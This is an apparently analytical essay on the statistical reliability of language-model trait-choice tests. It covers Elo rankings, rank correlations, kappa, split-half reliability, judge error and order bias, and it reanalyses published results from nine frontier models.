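# How stable are language models' trait choices? Reruns, rewording, topics and conversations

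## How a trait-choice test works and what reliability means for it

Companies that build chat assistants on large language models train the models to write in a particular manner, such as patient, brisk or joking. Developers call this character training. In *Lecture 13* of a 2026 course on how developers turn raw text predictors into assistants, Lambert defines it as training that puts traits, values and manner into the model's weights, so that one stable persona underlies every conversation.

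A trait-choice test checks the results of character training by inferring a model's preferences from its writing. As Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Open Character Training*, the test requires a model to adopt one of two named traits in its reply, without saying which. Thousands of such choices yield a trait ranking, the order of all tested traits from most to least often chosen. Researchers have also asked models about themselves directly, using personality questionnaires written for people or, in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), having models state which of two attributes they would rather have. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues inferred preferences from writing instead because a model's description of itself may predict little about how it writes when, for example, a user wants help with a spreadsheet.

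### One trial

Each trial begins with a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Maiya and colleagues tell the model that it is an AI system about to talk to a person, and that it must choose one of two traits, listed as Choice 1 and Choice 2, and express it throughout the conversation. They also tell it not to reveal its choice, because doing so would be "jarring and confusing to your conversational partner".

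The test draws the two traits at random from a list of 144 single words. Some describe a way of writing (concise, verbose, poetic), some describe a temperament (calm, anxious, fierce), and a few are traits that hardly any developer wants (sycophantic, arrogant, foolish). The list makes 10,296 possible pairs. A few pairs are opposites, many more have no obvious relation, such as mystical and tactical, and others are near-synonyms, such as systematic and methodical. A verdict between those last two must be nearly a coin toss, so their order could easily flip between runs even if the model hasn't changed.

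The model then replies to a user message drawn at random from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the reply and decides which of the two traits it shows. Suppose the pair is patient and blunt, and the user asks why some code fails. If the reply goes through the error line by line and the judge picks patient, this counts as a win for patient over blunt.

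The test records which trait the judge saw in the reply, not which trait the model chose. A one-line refusal may show neither trait. If a model chooses "mystical" but writes a reply that is only vague, the judge could pick "approximate" instead. If a model ignores the instruction and writes as it usually does, the judge will still pick whichever trait is closer to that usual style. Nobody can tell these cases from a real choice by the verdicts alone. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as the judge may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters and a second judge. The concern has some force here because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the sample replies used in their character training.

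The position of the options may also affect which one a model chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which tests choices between tasks rather than traits, found that several models strongly favor one position, and it corrects its scores for this. A trait-choice test could detect this bias by asking about the same pair twice, with the options swapped the second time. Maiya and colleagues swap the order when a judge compares the coherence of two replies, but they don't describe doing so for the trait choices. Random pairing should spread the bias fairly evenly over the traits, though each choice would be noisier.

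### From verdicts to a ranking

Maiya and colleagues collect 25,000 replies and judgments, but each pair of traits is compared only 2.4 times on average, far too few to establish which of the two a model prefers. The ranking instead pools the roughly 350 trials in which each trait appears against many others. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), one of the test's creators, compares the procedure to a tournament of thousands of head-to-head matches.

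An Elo score is a rating computed from wins and losses, familiar from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the expected odds. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 200-point lead a little over three to one, and equal ratings an even chance. A trait rated R<sub>A</sub> beats a trait rated R<sub>B</sub> with probability 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>). A win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, which lets the method compare two traits that were never paired. *AI Revealed Preferences* gets the 400-point scale by fitting a strength for each option, where a difference of ln 10 (about 2.3) means odds of ten to one, and multiplying by 400/ln 10, so that this difference becomes 400 points. Only differences between scores are meaningful. In Maiya and colleagues' results the most common score is about 1000, and a trait can rise only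 if others fall.

A rank correlation measures how similarly two rankings order the same items, on a scale from -1 to 1. The usual version, Spearman's rho, is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where d is the difference between an item's places in the two rankings and n is the number of items. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026), which ran the trait-choice test on nine frontier models, used Spearman's rho because the order of Elo scores means more than their size. In a long list, items can differ by many places between the two rankings even when rho is high. With 144 traits, a rho of 0.9 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 19 places, enough to move a trait from 40th to 59th.

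### The three instruction wordings

Maiya and colleagues ran their experiment with three versions of the phrase in the system prompt that sets how the model should choose a trait. The model was asked to choose the trait it "would most like to adopt", the trait that "feels most like you", or a trait "randomly".

They present this as a stability check, but the main text refers to the stability of the preferences, while Appendix G refers to the stability of the changes that character training induces. The changes could be stable even if the preferences were not, because the ranking could look quite different under each wording while training still pushed the same few traits upward every time.

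The published evidence, in Appendix G, covers how trait scores changed with training. Its nine charts, one for each combination of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and three wordings, show the five traits that gained the most Elo points and the five that lost the most for each trained persona. A reader can compare the charts by eye, but they show only ten of the 144 traits for any one persona, chosen because they moved furthest. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a correlation between the rankings from the three wordings or a count of the traits that recur from chart to chart. The paper does give average rank correlations of 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after, but these compare the three models with one another.

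Paraphrase agreement is agreement between results from instructions that are worded differently but mean the same thing. The missing figure would not measure this, because the three instructions differ in meaning. What a model would like to be and what feels most like it could differ for good reasons, as they do for people. For example, before any character training, Gemma's highest-scoring trait under the first wording is "anxious", and it would be interesting to know whether "anxious" also scores highest when the question is what feels most like Gemma.

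If a model perfectly followed the instruction to choose randomly, and the judge made no mistakes, every trait would win about half its matches and any ranking would be due to chance. If the ranking under "randomly" nevertheless resembled the ranking under "most like to adopt", the similarity would have two possible explanations. The preferences might be robust, or the instruction to choose might have little effect, with the test mostly picking up the model's habitual style or the judge's habits of reading.

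### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely the results of a measurement agree when it is repeated. Validity is whether it measures what people take it to measure. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, illustrates reliability with a thermometer whose readings for one healthy person jump by several degrees from one measurement to the next. That thermometer cannot detect a fever, even if the theory behind it is sound.

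The observed correlation between a measure and an outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the correlation can be at most √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the criterion contains no error. So if a trait ranking agreed only weakly with its own rerun, we could learn very little from a poor match between the ranking and, say, users' descriptions of the model. The model might have no stable character, or the test might just be noisy.

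High reliability, however, does not guarantee validity. Lin's second thermometer example is a clinical thermometer dropped into boiling water, which steadily returns the highest reading on its scale. Scores can be "reproducible yet invalid". In a trait-choice test, a judge that took every numbered list as a sign of the trait "systematic" would push that trait up in run after run. The ranking would be stable, but it would partly reflect how the judge interprets lists.

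A ranking can be stable in several senses, and stability in one does not guarantee stability in the others. The narrowest is rerun reliability, the agreement between two runs of the identical test on the identical model, which psychologists call test-retest reliability. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against relying on a temperature of zero to secure it (temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words), because outputs can still vary with rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, changes to the provider's infrastructure, or unannounced updates to the model. Running an "identical" test can mean replaying the same trait pairs with the same user messages, or drawing new pairs and messages from the same pools. The second kind of rerun lets in more chance, but it is the fairer check on a ranking that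 is supposed to describe the model rather than one particular draw of messages.

A model can pass that check and still choose differently when the same question is reworded. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. Rerunning the test with the original labels could not have revealed this. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), which uses forced choices between values, allows for this combination of results. It repeats some scenarios with each model after three to four weeks and counts the share of identical choices. If that share is high but the choices shift with the framing of the story, the model is consistent on a given prompt but sensitive to framing. In a trait-choice test, the trait names can be reworded as well as the instruction, and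 near-synonyms such as "calm" and "stoic" or "humorous" and "playful" differ slightly in meaning.

The ranking may also change with context, meaning the topic, task, user or conversation so far. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) focuses on this kind of variation in models' choices between countries. Such variation is not obviously a defect of the test. A model that is playful in fiction and methodical in code may have a regular context profile, a pattern of trait preferences across contexts, just as someone who jokes at dinner but not at a funeral can have a stable personality. The standard test cannot show this pattern because it draws user messages at random and pools the results. Suppose half the messages ask for stories and half for code, and a model picks playful nine times in ten for stories and one time in ten for code. Playful then wins half its matches and lands in the middle of the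 ranking, next to traits the model is indifferent to in every context.

### Why the rerun comes first

Maiya and colleagues designed the test to detect what character training does to a model. Interpreting a shift after training requires knowing how much scores shift when the test is rerun on an unchanged model. As a rough estimate, if a trait appears in about 350 independent trials against evenly matched opponents, chance alone gives its Elo score a standard error of about 19 points, and the difference between two runs a standard error of about 26. A 25-point gain after training could therefore easily be chance. The noise would be larger if matches were lopsided or trials were not independent, so the formula cannot replace an actual rerun.

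The same goes for whole rankings. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranks prompts, not traits, by how well models do with them on a set of school mathematics problems. With 50 problems per evaluation, rankings from different random seeds had average correlations of only 0.46 to 0.76, depending on the model. A researcher who changed something between two such runs and found a correlation of 0.6 might well attribute the difference in rankings to that change, even though a different seed alone could have produced it.

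As of December 2026, there appears to be no published rerun correlation for the trait-choice test. Maiya and colleagues give none. Krishna and colleagues report 10,256 trials per model, slightly less than one per possible pair, with neither a rerun nor a check on wording. *CompanionBench* (2026), which ranks AI systems by how well they provide emotional companionship, ran its judging twice under identical settings, and its main rankings from the two passes correlated at 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. Repeating the judging would also be the easiest first step for trait choices, but it would test only the judge. Testing whether the model makes the same choices again requires having it write the replies again.

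## Measuring agreement between two trait rankings

A model with a steady preference will often choose differently when given the same choice again. Suppose it picks patient over blunt with probability p, and each choice is independent of the last. The probability that it makes the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)², where the first term is the chance of picking patient both times and the second is the chance of picking blunt both times. If p is 80%, this is 0.64 + 0.04, so the two choices match only 68% of the time. For them to match 90% of the time, p would have to be about 95%.

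The user's message usually affects which trait a model picks, so agreement between runs depends on whether a rerun replays the old messages or draws new ones. Suppose a model choosing between two traits always picks "patient" for half the messages and picks it 60% of the time for the rest. It then picks "patient" 80% of the time overall. Two runs agree 68% of the time if the second draws new messages and 76% of the time if it replays the old ones.

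### What Cohen's kappa corrects

Percent agreement means little until we know how often unrelated answers would match. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes on medical statistics, gives an invented example in which one observer answers yes for 20 of 100 cases and another answers no for all 100. They agree on 80 cases, although the second observer may not have looked at any of them.

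Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the rates at which the two sides give each answer, then adding the products. For the two observers it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The notes also include real data from 94 schoolchildren who said whether they had ever smoked, once on a form and once in an interview. Their answers matched 91.5% of the time, against 57.2% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.80.

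In a trait-choice test, kappa depends heavily on which trials are included. If two runs each test a single pair, patient and blunt, 1,000 times and patient wins 80% of the time, the runs agree on 68% of trials. Two unrelated lists that were each 80% patient would agree just as often, so kappa is 0. If the runs instead test 1,000 different pairs, each with an 80% favorite that is listed first in half of the pairs, they again agree on 68% of trials, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.36. The preferences are equally strong in both cases, but kappa reflects whether the runs agree on how the choice varies from pair to pair, and a single pair has no such variation. Kappa also discounts the 68% agreement that two runs would reach by picking Choice 1 80% of the time whatever the traits, if both listed the traits in the same order.

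Kappa also shrinks when one answer dominates. Suppose each run records the truly preferred trait 90% of the time, so that two runs agree on 82% of trials. The formula in *Measurement in Health and Disease* then gives a kappa of 0.64 for a trait that is truly preferred in half its pairs, but only 0.25 for a trait like sycophantic, which is preferred in perhaps 5% of its pairs, even though the measurement is equally accurate for both. I would therefore give little weight to the conventional labels, such as "good" for 0.61 to 0.80, which the notes offer only as a guide.

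### Comparing whole rankings

A ranking can be much steadier than the choices behind it, because each trait's score averages over many choices. Spearman's rho is the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, but it has no simple meaning in terms of individual choices.

Kendall's tau is the share of trait pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means 90% of the pairs keep their order and 10% flip. Tau is normally lower than Spearman's rho for the same data. With bell-shaped scores, a rho of 0.86 goes with a tau of about 0.67, so the two are not interchangeable.

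*AI Cartography* (2026) reports a rho of 0.86 and a tau of 0.66 for a leaderboard that ranks language models by benchmark results, not traits. The figures compare the published ranks with ranks from a statistical estimate of each model's general ability. A rho of 0.86 implies a tau of about 0.66, so the lower tau alone is not good evidence of the local disruption that the paper infers from it. Changes at the very top of the ranking are better evidence. Only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed within the top tenth.

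People who read a trait ranking mostly look at the top, so it is natural to report how many traits two top tens share. Two unrelated rankings of 144 traits would have 0.7 traits in common in their top tens on average, so even an overlap of four is far more than expected by chance. But the overlap is sensitive to small changes near the cutoff. If the scores are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, the traits in 10th and 11th place are typically about five points apart, so a trait can drop out of the top ten when the scores have barely changed. The overlap also misses changes below the cutoff, such as a trait falling from 11th to 90th.

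### Reliability as a share of variance

Psychologists usually define reliability by splitting each score into a true score and an error. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* illustrates this with students who flip a coin before giving their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the average of ten answers from one student comes close to the real age. The true score is the average we would get if we repeated the measurement endlessly, and reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores.

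In psychology this variance is normally between people, but in a trait ranking it is between the traits of a single model, because the test ranks traits. Revelle and Condon point out in *Reliability from α to ω* that reliability depends on who takes a test as well as on the test itself, because a more varied group raises it. Similarly, the reliability of a trait ranking depends on which traits are listed. Adding more words that models rarely choose, such as foolish and arrogant, would widen the spread of scores and raise the ranking's reliability, even if the order of the other traits became no more certain.

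A true score in this sense also includes anything that stays the same from run to run, whether or not it belongs to the trait. Revelle and Condon give the example of the questionnaire item "I enjoy a lively party", where the answer depends partly on what a person understands by "lively". If a model has an odd but consistent understanding of "organic" or "cool", its effect will show up as signal in a rerun.

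The intraclass correlation estimates reliability from repeated runs. In its simplest form, it is the variance between traits divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) distinguishes six forms for different designs, which can give very different results. Some forms are lower when one run's scores are all higher than another's, while others are unaffected. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both kinds, because a gap between them reveals a systematic difference between the runs. One run's Elo scores can't all be higher than another's, because the average score is fixed. The intraclass correlation detects a change of scale, which rho misses. If a second run gave the same order with every gap twice as wide, rho would be 1 and the intraclass correlation would be 0.8.

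Researchers also have to choose between reporting the reliability of one run and that of an average of several. If one run has a reliability of 0.75, the average of two has 0.86 and the average of four has 0.92. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* advises choosing according to how people will use the measurement. So researchers who rerun a trait-choice test four times to check it, but expect others to run it once, should report the single-run figure of 0.75.

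These figures come from the Spearman-Brown formula. If one run has reliability r, the average of n runs has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). The formula also lets researchers estimate reliability from a single run. They split its trials into two random halves, compute a ranking from each and correlate the two rankings. Each half has only half the data, so the correlation r between them understates the reliability of the full run. The formula with n = 2 corrects it to 2r / (1 + r), which raises a correlation of 0.60 to 0.75.

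Trials that use the same user message should all go in the same half of the split. If a message that favors playful replies appears in both halves, the halves will agree for a reason that a new draw of messages would not reproduce. ValueArena (2026), a leaderboard that rates models on how well they fit written descriptions of character, has the same problem in its error estimates. It resamples individual judgments, not scenarios, and notes that its confidence intervals are too narrow when there are few scenarios.

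### How much noise to expect

We can estimate the reliability of a trait ranking from just the number of trials and an assumed spread of true scores. Krishna and colleagues ran 10,256 trials per model. Each trial involves two of the 144 traits, so a trait appears about 142 times. If it wins half of those trials, the standard error of its win rate (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.25/142), or 0.042. Near a win rate of one half, a change of 0.01 corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so the standard error of the trait's Elo score is about 29 points.

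If the true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, their variance is 2,500. With an error variance of about 850, the reliability is 2,500/3,350, or about 0.75. The table compares this with the reliability for the 25,000 trials that Maiya and colleagues used.

| Trials | Appearances per trait | Standard error of win rate | Standard error of Elo score | Reliability if true spread is 50 | Reliability if true spread is 100 |
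|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,256 | 142 | 0.042 | 29 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 25,000 | 347 | 0.027 | 19 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The spread of the true scores matters more here than the number of trials. An indecisive model's scores bunch around 1000, so its ranking will be unreliable even in a large test.

The calculation assumes independent trials and win rates near one half. A trait 250 points above the average wins about 81% of its matches, which raises its standard error from 29 to about 37 points.

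It also assumes that the researchers fit all the scores to all the trials at once. Chess ratings are instead updated after every game. If trait scores were updated this way, with a common limit of 32 points per match, each score would depend mostly on the trait's last few dozen matches. Its standard error would stay near 53 points no matter how many trials came before, and even with a true spread of 100 points the reliability would be only 0.78. Maiya and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues both calculated Elo scores from the judge's verdicts, but neither paper specifies whether the scores were fit all at once or updated after each match. Anyone estimating the noise in their rankings would need to check their public code first.

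### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random error in either of two rankings pulls the correlation between them toward zero. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how to undo this. One divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

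Suppose two models' trait rankings correlate at 0.70. If each ranking has a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93, and the models have nearly the same preferences. If each has a reliability of 0.92, the corrected correlation is 0.76 and they differ quite a bit. Interpreting the published correlation therefore requires knowing the rankings' reliability, which nobody has reported.

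The correction can produce values above 1, which Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting as 1.0. He also warns against using corrected correlations in significance tests or as a substitute for precise measurement. Some psychometricians object to the correction altogether. Revelle and Condon cite Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who argue that a statistical true score is only an expected score, and that treating it as the thing one wanted to measure is an unproven step. The objection also applies to trait rankings. A corrected correlation estimates how similar two rankings would be after endless trials of this test, with this judge and these trait names, but the models' characters may not be that similar. The estimate is still enough for deciding how much of a difference between two rankings is due to chance.

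### Nine frontier models

Krishna and colleagues tested models from nine developers as of early 2026, mostly using smaller versions to save money, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested the older GPT-4o to compare it with GPT-5.1. They released all 102,560 replies.

Across the 36 pairs of the nine models, the correlations between trait rankings range from 0.636, for Qwen 3 and Trinity, to 0.906, for Claude and GPT-5.1, with a mean of 0.763. Krishna and colleagues conclude that developers have converged on a structured, precise and analytical manner. All nine models place foolish and sycophantic among their 15 least chosen traits.

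Correcting for noise could only strengthen this conclusion, since it raises every correlation. At a reliability of 0.92 the mean would become 0.83. At 0.75 it would become slightly more than 1, which is impossible except by chance, and the correlation for Claude and GPT-5.1 would become 1.2. The reliability can't be as low as 0.75 for those two models. With independent errors, two rankings cannot correlate at 0.906, apart from sampling error, unless the product of their reliabilities is at least 0.906². So either both are near 0.91 or one is higher still. (If the models answered the same pairs and messages, their errors may not have been independent, and this floor would be lower.)

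Other figures in the paper also suggest that GPT-5.1's reliability is high. Its scores on 17 traits that Krishna and colleagues class as creative average 757, which is 243 points below neutral. That gap alone implies a standard deviation of at least 89 points across all 144 traits. With a standard error of 29 points, the reliability would then be at least 0.89.

We know much less about the other models. Krishna and colleagues found that the scores of Ministral and Grok 4 cluster more tightly around the middle, which should make their rankings less reliable. The lowest, highest and mean correlations are compatible even with the extreme possibility that all nine models have the same true ranking and differ only in noise. If Claude and GPT-5.1 had reliabilities of 0.91, and Qwen 3 and Trinity had reliabilities of 0.64, the correlations within these two pairs would match the published extremes.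 The expected correlation between Claude and Qwen 3 would be 0.76, which matches the published mean.

Krishna and colleagues report that models with more tightly bunched scores are more creative, with a correlation of 0.87, but differences in noise might also explain part of this finding. They measure creativity by the average Elo score of the creative traits, which is below 1000 for every model. A model that chose more randomly would have all its scores closer to 1000, which would raise this average and make the model count as more creative. Comparing the ranks of the creative traits could separate the two explanations, because ranks don't change when all the scores shrink toward 1000 in proportion.

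### Why middle-ranked traits move most

Krishna and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each trait's rank across the nine models. It averages 9.2 places for the 20 traits with the highest average rank, 22.5 for those ranked 51 to 100, and 15.7 for the lowest group. They conclude that models agree on which traits to express and which to avoid, but develop distinct personalities through the traits in between, such as poetic (standard deviation 36.8), contemplative (34.9) and playful (31.1).

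Noise alone would produce a similar pattern. *Modeling the variability of rankings* (Hall and Miller, 2010) gives the example of university rankings from 2005 to 2008, in which Harvard came first every year while New York University placed 56th, 43rd, 49th and 40th. The paper explains that scores tend to be far apart at the extremes and close together in the middle, so an error of the same size moves a middle item past many more neighbors. It also proves that, with bell-shaped scores and a long list, the number of top places that one can trust to be exactly right grows only roughly with the fourth root of the amount of data, so doubling that number takes 16 times as many trials.

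When trait scores have a spread of about 100 Elo points, a ten-point range contains five or six traits in the middle of the ranking but only about two near 10th place. An error of 29 points moves a trait about 16 places in the middle and about five near the top. The last column of the table below shows the expected results if all nine models had the same true scores, following a bell curve with a spread of 100 points, and differed only by this error.

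| Average rank of the traits | Standard deviation of rank found by Krishna and colleagues | Approximate value from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9.2 | 6 |
| 21 to 50 | 18.5 | 12 |
| 51 to 100 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 100 to 144 | 15.7 | 9 |

The shape is nearly the same, but the measured values are about one and a half times as large. So under these assumptions the models do differ, and noise accounts for roughly two fifths of the variance in most of the groups. The real differences don't seem to be concentrated in the middle.

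Comparing ranks could not establish that models differ more on the middle traits, even if the data had no noise. If models differed by 40 Elo points on every trait, from structured to foolish, the middle traits would still change rank the most. The standard deviation of the Elo scores within the same four groups would avoid this problem, and the public data are enough to calculate it.

The table also bears on Krishna and colleagues' finding that agreement is weaker at the bottom of the ranking (15.7) than at the top (9.2), which they connect with research suggesting that training amplifies traits better than it suppresses them. But their bottom group has more than twice as many traits as the top group and reaches much further into the crowded middle of the ranking, and noise alone gives a similar ratio between the two figures.

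Still, I think Krishna and colleagues are probably right that the models differ in style. The traits with the widest disagreement are mostly related to one another, whereas independent errors would be as likely to affect "methodical" or "cautious" as "poetic". The ranks for "poetic" have a standard deviation of 36.8 places, not far below the roughly 42 that random ranks would give.

The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 has even clearer cases. Poetic fell from 29th to 124th. With a spread of about 100 points, that is a drop of around 190 points, more than four times the standard error of a difference between two runs (41 points). Noise could push a generally unpopular trait toward the middle, but it could hardly lift one to 29th. Patient rose from 79th to 17th, about three standard errors. Mystical, which Krishna and colleagues also mention, fell from 111th to 136th, but that is only about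 two standard errors, and chance alone would move about six of the 144 traits that far.

### How the public data could decide

A split-half analysis would replace these assumptions with measurements, without requiring new model replies. For each model, it would randomly divide the 10,256 trials into two halves of 5,128, keeping trials with the same user message in the same half. It would then compute Elo scores in each half and correlate the two rankings. Averaging the results over several hundred random splits would keep the estimate from depending on any single split.

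The halves should correlate at about 0.86 if the full rankings have a reliability of 0.92, and at about 0.60 if the reliability is 0.75. These values are far enough apart to give a clear result for most models. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives each model's reliability, which can be used to correct all 36 correlations between models. If the corrected values clustered near 1, the nine models would share one ranking, and their apparent personalities would be mostly noise. If the correlation between Qwen 3 and Trinity stayed near 0.7 after correction, the difference between their rankings would be real.

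The claim about the middle of the ranking can be tested by comparing the ranks from half of Claude's trials with those from the other half, and then with those from half of Grok's trials. Both comparisons use the same number of trials, so noise should affect them similarly, at least for models with similar spreads. If "playful" moves 25 places between the two halves of Claude's trials and 27 places between Claude and Grok, we learn almost nothing about how the two models differ. If it moves 10 places within Claude's trials, 10 within Grok's and 40 between the two models, Krishna and colleagues are right about that trait.

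However, both halves of a split come from the same test period and use the same judge model. The analysis would therefore miss any change in a model from one week to the next, and it would count the judge's consistent mistakes as part of the model's character.

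## Running the same test again

Only a rerun can show whether a trait-choice test would give the same ranking next week. Even if the researchers change nothing on purpose, the model will sample different words, the test will draw different traits and user messages, and the judge will make different mistakes. The Elo calculation may process the matches in another order, and the provider may have updated the model. A tendency to favor whichever trait comes first is harder to notice by comparing runs, because it can distort all of them in the same way.

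### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investments by answering with a single letter. They prove that the random draw is equivalent to adding noise to each score and picking the token with the highest total, with the temperature setting determining the size of the noise. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the model always picks the token with the highest score.

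Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model picks patient over blunt 90% of the time when users ask for advice and 40% of the time when they ask for code, and each kind of request makes up half the messages. Patient wins 65% of the time, a lead of 108 Elo points. At temperature zero, the model would always pick patient for advice and blunt for code, so the two traits would tie. This example treats the choice as a single token. In a trait-choice test, the choice shows in a whole reply, but a model's single most likely reply would similarly hide how close the decision was.

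Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the win rate more precise if the rerun draws new messages. Each trial still ends in a win or a loss, and the standard error depends only on the win rate and the number of trials. Temperature zero helps only when a rerun reuses the same pairs with the same messages, and high agreement then shows little more than that the computer repeated a calculation.

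Lin warns that some research software stores replies and returns the stored one when a prompt is repeated, which can make reruns falsely agree. He advises switching this off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. He also suggests rerunning a test until the confidence interval is narrow enough, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. If a trait's score has a standard error of 29 points in one run, narrowing the 95% interval to ±20 points would take about eight runs.

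### The order of the Elo updates

*Elo Uncovered* (2023) describes how to isolate the effect of match order by reshuffling the same 1,000 results between two models many times and recomputing the ratings each time. The ratings can change because updating them after every match gives the latest matches the most weight. If a match can move a rating by at most 32 points and the opponents are evenly matched, a win 15 matches before the end counts about half as much as a win in the last match.

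*HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard of how well language models write humor, applied this kind of shuffling to 10,800 matches. The standard deviation of a model's final rating was below 38 points, which the paper describes as small because the models' ratings span more than 200 points. The same error would matter more in a trait ranking. If trait scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a 38-point error would move a trait in the middle of a list of 144 by about 22 places.

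This error is easy to remove because doing so requires no new replies. *HumorRank* averages the ratings over the shuffles, and with 100 shuffles a 38-point error would shrink to about 4 points. Fitting all the scores to all the matches at once avoids the problem.

### What judge errors do to the scores

Suppose the judge names the wrong trait with probability e. It credits a trait with a win either when the trait won and the judge is right, or when the trait lost and the judge is wrong. A trait with a true win rate of p therefore has an apparent win rate of

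p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) give a plausible figure for e from a different task. They had GPT-4o judge whether a model's advice on a moral dilemma supported a particular action, and its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of 100 answers. If e is 12%, a trait that truly wins 90% of its matches against an opponent appears to win 80.4%, and its lead shrinks from 382 to 245 Elo points. A true win rate of 60% appears as 57.6%, and the lead shrinks from 70 to 53 points. A trait that always wins appears to win 88% of the time, a lead of 346 points.

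Errors of this kind preserve the true order of the traits but shrink the gaps between them, while the sampling noise stays the same size. With a standard error of 29 points and a true spread of 50, the ranking's reliability would fall from 0.75 to about 0.63. Compensating for the errors would take 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many trials, or about 1.7 times as many here.

The compression also complicates a finding on character training. Maiya and colleagues report that the standard deviation of trait scores rises dramatically after training, and describe the trained assistant as more "opinionated". But training may also make the model's style more pronounced and so easier for the judge to recognize. If the judge's error rate fell from 20% to 5%, the spread of scores would grow by about half even if the model's choices had not changed.

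Real judges make some errors more often than others. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4o's disagreements with people mostly involved ambiguous answers, and a judge of traits will probably confuse calm with stoic more often than calm with fierce. It may also favor particular traits. Suppose a judge credits "systematic" with 20% of the matches it lost but misses only 4% of those it won. If the trait wins half its matches, it will appear to win 58% of them, which raises its score by about 56 points. The judge's average error rate is still 12%, but now the error moves the trait up the ranking. Every rerun with the same judge will reproduce this error, though switching judges could reveal it.

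### Order bias and order swaps

To describe a model that favors the first option, we can add a term to the choice model behind Elo scores. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of the two traits on a log-odds scale, and let b be a bonus for coming first:

probability of choosing the first trait = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂ + b)))

If b is ln 3, or about 1.1, the model picks the first of two equally attractive traits 75% of the time, which is equivalent to an advantage of 191 Elo points for the first position.

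Suppose that patient and blunt are equally attractive to this model, and the test presents them in both orders. Patient wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second, so it wins half its matches overall and the model looks neutral. But the model picks the same trait in both orders only 37.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.25 for patient, plus 0.25 × 0.75 for blunt). An indifferent model without the bias would pick the same trait in both orders 50% of the time.

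In general, if patient wins with probability p₁ when it comes first and p₂ when it comes second, the choices in a swapped pair of trials agree with probability ½ + 2(p₁ − ½)(p₂ − ½). This falls below one half only when the order determines which trait is the favorite. Many pairs aren't evenly matched, so a biased model could score well above 50% across a test. Researchers can correct for this by repeating some trials in the original order and others with the order swapped. For any pair, agreement in the original order, averaged over the two possible orders, exceeds agreement after a swap by (p₁ − p₂)². In the example, agreement is 62.5% in the original order and 37.5% after a swap, and the difference is (0.75 − 0.25)² = 0.25. A rerun that kept the original order would show only the 62.5% agreement, so the model would seem to have preferences that it lacks.

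Presenting each pair in both orders also doesn't fully cancel the bias when the model has a preference. Suppose it would pick patient over blunt 75% of the time without the bias. With the bias, it picks patient 90% of the time when patient comes first and 50% when patient comes second. The average is 70%, so patient's lead shrinks from 191 to 147 points. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by taking the log-odds of choosing the first option in each order, subtracting one from the other and halving the result, which cancels b and recovers the 75%.

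Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that the bias mostly affects close decisions. They had seven open models compare pairs of investments with different returns and risks, and counted how often a model chose the same position in both orders. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two investments were about equally attractive. The models' choices came directly from their internal scores, so random sampling cannot explain these figures. In a trait-choice test, we should therefore expect order to matter little when the choice is between patient and sycophantic, but a lot when it is between calm and stoic.

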